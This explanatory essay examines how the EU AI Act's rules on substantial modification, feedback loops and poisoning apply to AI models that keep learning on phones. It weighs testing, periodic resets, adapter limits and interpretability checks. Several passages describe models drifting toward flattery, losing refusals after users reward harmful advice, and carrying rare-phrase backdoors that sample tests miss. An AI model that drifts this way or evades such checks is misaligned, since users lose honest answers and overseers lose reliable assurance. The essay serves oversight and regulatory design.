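The AI Act places its strictest requirements for AI systems on those it classifies as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. *Article 43*, paragraph 4, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the first assessment should have covered the change.

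This resembles the FDA's plan, except in who checks it. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. A company that sells hiring software could therefore decide which changes to expect, assess them, and later rely on that assessment to avoid a new one. Authorities can examine the documentation but don't have to approve it first. Medical devices instead go through the procedure in the EU's medical device law, which can involve an independent body.

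*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that providers can choose how many changes to include in the first assessment, and that the more they include, the fewer new assessments they will need. The paper also discusses whether routine retraining could count as a substantial modification. In its example, an employer retrains hiring software on the last twelve months of applications, and the software becomes slightly better for some demographic groups and worse for others.

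Even a change that stays within the plan can cause problems in other systems that use the model's output. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. Other systems use its score to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to decide when to alert staff on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what its scores mean for the other systems. The alerts could get worse even though nobody changed the alert system. A personal agent that passes its work to other software could cause the same problem, and a test of the agent alone would not reveal it.

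### Feedback loops and poisoning

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence a system's future inputs. Suppose hiring software gives high scores to graduates of one university. If the company mostly hires people with high scores and the software then trains on who was hired, the training data will seem to confirm the original bias.

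Flattery might also fit this description, since a flattering answer can produce an approving reply that the model then learns from, but it is unclear whether flattery counts as a "biased output." Paragraph 5, on poisoning, requires protection against unauthorized third parties. That covers an attacker who tampers with a model, but not an owner whose everyday reactions teach an agent to skip its warnings.

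*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets these provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance and identifies legal shortcomings in them. A robustness guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, covers losses of accuracy and robustness in its section on systems that continue to learn. Such rules would be harder to apply to a model that still does its job well but has become less honest.

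### When the rules apply, and to whom

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The article will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

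The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 15 and 43(4). It did not postpone Article 43 either, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those it postponed.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption is hard to apply to a model that keeps learning, because its weights could change every night while its design, in the ordinary sense, stays the same.

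An ordinary personal assistant, such as one that drafts emails, would probably not be high-risk unless somebody used it for one of the high-risk purposes listed in the Act. Under the amended Act, software used only for user assistance or convenience, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component of a product. Software whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts as one.

People can easily begin such a use without meaning to. In another of CERRE's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool on a general chat system and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The outcome is less clear if personnel staff merely ask a general assistant to summarize and compare applications. An agent could also carry out a high-risk task that nobody chose to use it for, and CERRE finds the existing rule poorly suited to this case. It warns that a low threshold would make many ordinary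 companies responsible as providers. Apple and Microsoft, which both offer assistants, are among the members that gave support or input to the series, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper.

A bigger obstacle is that general-purpose assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment. Without a tested baseline and a defined purpose, nobody can say whether a change is substantial.

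Supervision would be difficult too. When the same company makes the model and the assistant, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible, and it can order the company to provide access to the system. But if the learning happens on phones and the adapters never leave them, the company may only be able to hand over the original model.

### What testing every device would take

Suppose a regulator required a test after every update on every phone. If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests, the probability that $n$ independent test requests show no failure is

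$$(1-p)^n$$

The probability of seeing no failures in 300 requests falls to 5 percent when the failure rate $p$ is 0.99 percent. A test of that size with no failures therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For a larger test of $n$ requests with no failures, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$.

The next table is based on answers of 100 tokens and a phone that generates 20 tokens per second. It excludes the time needed to read the requests and judge the answers.

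| Requests, all without failure | Failure rate below | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 42 hours |

Twenty-five minutes of testing is practical if the phone updates once a night while charging, but it is about eight times as long as the three minutes of training the median user needed in the movie-tagging experiment on an iPhone. A phone that updated ten times a day would spend over four hours on tests. A failure rate of 1 percent is also not especially low. If a million people each made one harmful request, the models could answer 10,000 of them.

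A pass mark of zero failures is also unrealistic. In one of the experiments with harmless training data, Qwen2.5-7B answered 2.1 percent of harmful requests before any further training. A model with a 2 percent failure rate would get through 300 requests without a failure only about once in 400 attempts, so phones would reject nearly every update.

It makes more sense to compare the updated model with the approved one, as the FDA recommends. Suppose the approved model fails 2 percent of the time. The phone tests the updated model on 400 randomly chosen requests, which takes 33 minutes, and rejects the update if the model fails on 14 or more. If the failure rate has doubled to 4 percent, the test detects this almost three times in four. If the failure rate hasn't changed, the test still rejects the update about 3 percent of the time, so with a million phones updating, about 30,000 would reject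 a harmless update every night.

That is tolerable on a phone, because only one night's learning is lost. The arithmetic has other limits that are harder to fix. It holds only for requests like those in the test, so it can't rule out a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase. A single failure rate would also miss a model that has become too strict or too agreeable, and testing for these separately would take more time.

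### Testing a sample of phones

When all phones share a model with the same weights, the developer can test one copy thoroughly before launch, as Google does for its keyboard. With personal adapters, the developer could test a random sample of phones. If 300 phones all pass, the same formula as before implies that probably fewer than 1 percent of all phones are faulty. Testing the sample takes 125 hours of phone time, while testing a million phones would take about 417,000.

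But 1 percent of a million is 10,000 phones, and the sample doesn't show which ones they are. Sampling is therefore good at finding faults in the training method that affect many people, but it does little to protect the person whose model has gone wrong. In the experiment where 2 percent of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, a sample of 300 would have included about six of them. Those six phones might still have passed, because standard tests did not detect the change in that model.

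The phones could run the test themselves and report only the number of failures, which would protect their owners' data. Google has collected averages this way for its keyboard models, but the phones that took part were probably unrepresentative, and volunteers for a test of personal adapters might be too.

### Returning to the approved version

A phone that keeps the original weights can easily return to the approved model by deleting its adapter. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria and a plan for restoring an earlier version. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but only after its staff noticed a problem with the newer one.

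Resetting the model on a schedule would work even if nobody noticed that it had drifted. If the phone updates every night and resets after 30 nights, its model is never more than 30 updates away from the approved one. Before release, the developer could then simulate many possible months of use and test the resulting models, which is impossible for a model that learns indefinitely without a reset.

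The main drawback of a monthly reset is that the user has to teach the model again each time. Retraining from messages stored on the phone would avoid this, but it may also bring back the problem the reset was meant to remove. Notes in a text file could preserve the user's preferences, though they have their own risks. A month may also be too long, since a reset limits how long a change can build up but not how harmful it can become in that time. The homework agent in OpenClaw-RL clearly changed its style after 36 problems.

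### Limiting how far an adapter may move

An adapter changes a layer's output for an input $x$ by $BAx$. The length of this change has an upper limit:

$$\lVert BAx\rVert \le \lVert BA\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$$

Here $\lVert BA\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the adapter can stretch any input. A developer could set a maximum $r$ and have the phone shrink any adapter that exceeds it:

$$BA \leftarrow BA \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{r}{\lVert BA\rVert}\right)$$

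If the maximum is 2 and an adapter reaches 8, the phone divides the adapter's effect by four. This takes very little computation. Unlike the limits in OpenClaw-RL, this maximum applies to the total distance from the approved model, so many small updates can't add up to a large change.

Choosing $r$ is difficult. The limit holds for one layer, but later layers can amplify a small change, and a slight change may be enough to make a model comply instead of refusing. Shrinking the adapter also removes some of what the user wanted it to learn.

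Researchers have tested several similar ideas, but as penalties during training rather than fixed limits. In the experiments with harmless training data, holding the important weights in place protected refusals poorly after training on mathematics, while matching the original model's scores on stored safety examples kept refusals close to their original level. The experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests limiting changes in the model's behavior rather than in its weights.

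Separating the fixed parts of a model from the learning parts, as proposed, does not by itself protect refusals. An adapter is a separate file that leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can still weaken refusals because the model uses both to produce every answer. A stronger separation would have the phone switch the adapter off while the model decides whether to refuse, then switch it back on to write the answer. The original model would then control refusals but not honesty or flattery, which depend on the wording of the whole answer.

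### Checking the model's internal features

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts considerable hope in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, software could check after every update whether those features were still intact. In its essay, the Initiative gives the hypothetical example of checking 50 features instead of trying thousands of requests. It argues that such a check could run more often than a behavioural test and might detect damage before the model's answers change. But it acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed model and that tools for following features through training don't exist yet.

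The experiments on refusals give some reasons for caution about how updates are checked. In Mistral, the safer of two updates changed the direction associated with refusing more than the other did, so a check that rejected any large change to that direction would have rejected the safer update. A check of whether the model can still recognize harm might pass a damaged model, since Guo and colleagues found that models seemed to keep this ability even when they lost their refusals.

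A quick check may be more useful for deciding when to run a slower one. After each update, the phone could compute the measure of change that Paula and colleagues used, which is based on next-word probabilities for fixed prompts. This is much faster than writing full answers because the model only has to read each prompt. The phone would run the 33-minute test whenever the measure exceeded a limit set for that model. It would also run the test every few weeks regardless of the measure, because an update can weaken refusals without changing much else.
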